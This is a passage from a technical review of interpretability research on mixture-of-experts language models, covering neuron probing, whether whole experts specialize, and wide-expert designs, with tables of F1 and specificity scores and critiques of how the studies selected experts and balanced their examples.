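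The table implies an average of about 0.7 clean features per expert with random initial weights and 1.0 with assigned features. Each expert has ten dimensions, so most of its space still went to overlapping features. The clean features matched the routing. With random initial weights, an expert with one clean feature ran on 9.6% of all inputs, but on 67% of inputs where that feature was the only one present. With assigned features, it ran on 100% of such inputs.

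In principle, enough experts can remove superposition completely. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a model with a separate expert for every possible set of active features. With 100 features and at most three active at once, this model would need 161,700 experts, each with three dimensions.

### Probing neurons inside language-model experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six mixture-of-experts language models with six dense ones. They tested 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, code and simple text properties such as capital letters. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how much their average activation differed between tokens with and without the concept, then trained linear probes on the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

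If one neuron carries a concept, extra neurons add little, so a small gap between the results for one neuron and for many suggests a less distributed code for that concept. The small gap does not show that the neuron is monosemantic, since the same neuron may also respond to something else.

Herbst and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which is 1 only if a classifier finds every example with no false positives. The mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the dense models in all four categories. Their advantage was largest with a single neuron, where their scores were often close to 1. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8, although Mixtral still beat its dense counterparts.

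Total size is unlikely to explain the gap. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size with seven times as many active parameters. Training data could contribute, because the study matched models by active size and, where possible, by family, but not by training data. Width could also contribute. One expert is much narrower than a dense MLP, which should lead more features to share neurons, but the study searched every expert in every layer for the best probe. The search covered about 1.05 million neurons in OLMoE and 352,000 in OLMo-7B.

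Searching so many experts also limits the data for each probe, because a probe used only the tokens that the router sent to its expert. The study began with 5,000 tokens per concept. The table shows how many of these an average expert would receive if routing were even.

| Model | Experts run | Experts or dense MLPs searched | Tokens available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 5,000 |
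| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 36 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | about 310 |

A quarter of the tokens formed the test set, or about 80 for an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper describes no third set of tokens for choosing the expert, so the researchers may have chosen it by its test score. The best of 6,144 noisy scores will usually be too high. This bias grows as routing becomes sparser, and so do the reported scores.

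Routing can also change the proportion of positive examples. The original tokens were half positive and half negative, so a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens routed to an expert contain the concept, the same classifier gets 0.95 on them. A high score may therefore reflect the router's sorting rather than a specialized neuron. Choosing the expert on separate tokens, then probing it and a dense MLP on the same balanced set, would address both problems.

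### Do whole experts have a single role?

Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as interpretable units. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert made its largest contributions to the residual stream, along with the tokens that the expert promoted, and had it write a one-sentence description. Another model used the description to distinguish ten passages from that expert from ten passages from others. For most experts in the three models tested, the F1 score was above 0.8. From the descriptions, they concluded that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX.

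To check the descriptions, they tested 30 OLMoE experts on new prompts written from the descriptions alone. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. Only eight experts run on each token, so this mainly shows that the router chose the right one. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. An average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens anyway, so the informative part of the test is the prompts written for the expert itself.

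As further evidence, Herbst and colleagues compared the tokens each expert promotes with the average for its layer, after grouping the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. In late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign that experts perform narrow tasks. But merging clusters can never increase the measure they used, so finer groupings tend to give higher scores whatever the experts do.

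Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue nearly the opposite about whole experts. In their view, each expert handles a collection of unrelated topics because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert, just as features that rarely occur together can share a neuron. Load balancing may add to this effect. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly splits each subject across many experts.

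For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 sparse autoencoder latents that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's latents fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs. They expected a coherent expert's latents to fall into one cluster, which seems too strict, since a subject such as medicine could easily cover several. Still, the results are closer to random assignment than to a single topic.

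They also retested Herbst and colleagues' method on the tokens that experts usually receive, not just those with the largest contributions. Only 15% of the examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.26.

| Method of describing an expert | OLMoE-1B-7B, mean F1 | gpt-oss-20b, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| List of the 100 most common tokens | 0.342 | 0.299 |
| Herbst and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.383 |
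| Lasy and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.492 |

In OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions made with the earlier method were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues also required a closer match between passage and description, so their scores can't be compared directly with the original ones. The change in examples probably matters most. As with SoLU neurons, a description can fit a unit's strongest activity but miss much of what the unit does. Lasy and colleagues' longer descriptions, which combine 45 latents per expert, still leave a lot unexplained.

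This disagreement is about whole experts, and both sides could be right about neurons. An expert that receives text about unrelated subjects might still have separate neurons for each subject. Korznikov and colleagues say that active units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic, but they cite another paper for this rather than testing it themselves. The probing results suggest otherwise for some concepts, but the size of the difference is uncertain because of how the experts were selected and because the balance of examples changed.

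### Experts that write to separate channels

Some researchers have redesigned the experts to make them easier to interpret. MoE-X uses wide experts with sparse ReLU neurons. Monet uses a very large number of experts, which according to Lasy and colleagues makes routing increasingly monosemantic. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 channels. A layer has 768 experts with eight neurons each, and 38 experts run on each token.

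The expert part of a layer's output is therefore sparse, with at most 38 of 768 channels nonzero. In a single matrix of all the experts' output weights, from 6,144 neurons to 768 channels, only one entry in 768 could be nonzero, while the input weights are dense. The design thus combines expert sparsity with sparse weights, as Gao and colleagues had suggested.

Mankash and colleagues trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of science text and code. The dense and wide-expert models used nearly the same computation per token, and a standard mixture-of-experts model was within about 3%. On held-out text, the wide-expert model had a slightly lower loss than the dense model (2.417 versus 2.452), but it stored more parameters (274 million versus 104 million). The standard mixture-of-experts model had 364 million parameters and a much lower loss of 2.220.

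Mankash and colleagues measured interpretability by generating descriptions of the channels automatically and having a language model rate how well they fitted new passages. A vague description can fit almost any passage, so the model also rated descriptions from other channels. If a channel's own description scores r and one from another channel scores q, the specificity is (r − q)/(1 − q).

| Model | What the researchers described | Correct description | Borrowed description | Specificity |
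|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Channels | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| | Rotated channels | 0.567 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| | SAE latents | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |
| Standard experts | Channels | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| | Rotated channels | 0.633 | 0.484 | 0.289 |
| Wide experts | Channels | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| | Rotated channels | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.384 |
| | SAE latents | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 |

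The correct descriptions fit about equally well in all the models. The wide-expert model scored higher because its descriptions were more distinctive, and rotating the channels removed most of this advantage. Routing alone did not help, since the model with standard experts scored below the dense model. This result does not contradict those of Herbst and colleagues, because it concerns the channels that all the experts share, not the neurons inside them.

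It is less clear how much of the gain requires experts. Each channel in the wide-expert model receives an expert's output on only about 5% of tokens, and this rare activity alone may make descriptions more distinctive. A dense model that kept only the 38 largest channels of each MLP output would be a useful comparison. The scores also come from only one trained model of each kind.

Some predictions in the wide-expert model still depend on many channels. After "A right angle is 90", the model gives "degrees" a probability of 0.715. Zeroing four channels with descriptions related to numbers and measurement, each in a different layer, lowered the score for "degrees" by 1.79, but its probability fell only to 0.670. For comparison, 95% of random sets of channels from the same layers lowered the score by less than 0.15. Separate output channels prevent experts in the same layer from overwriting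 one another's outputs, but attention and later layers can still combine them into a distributed code.
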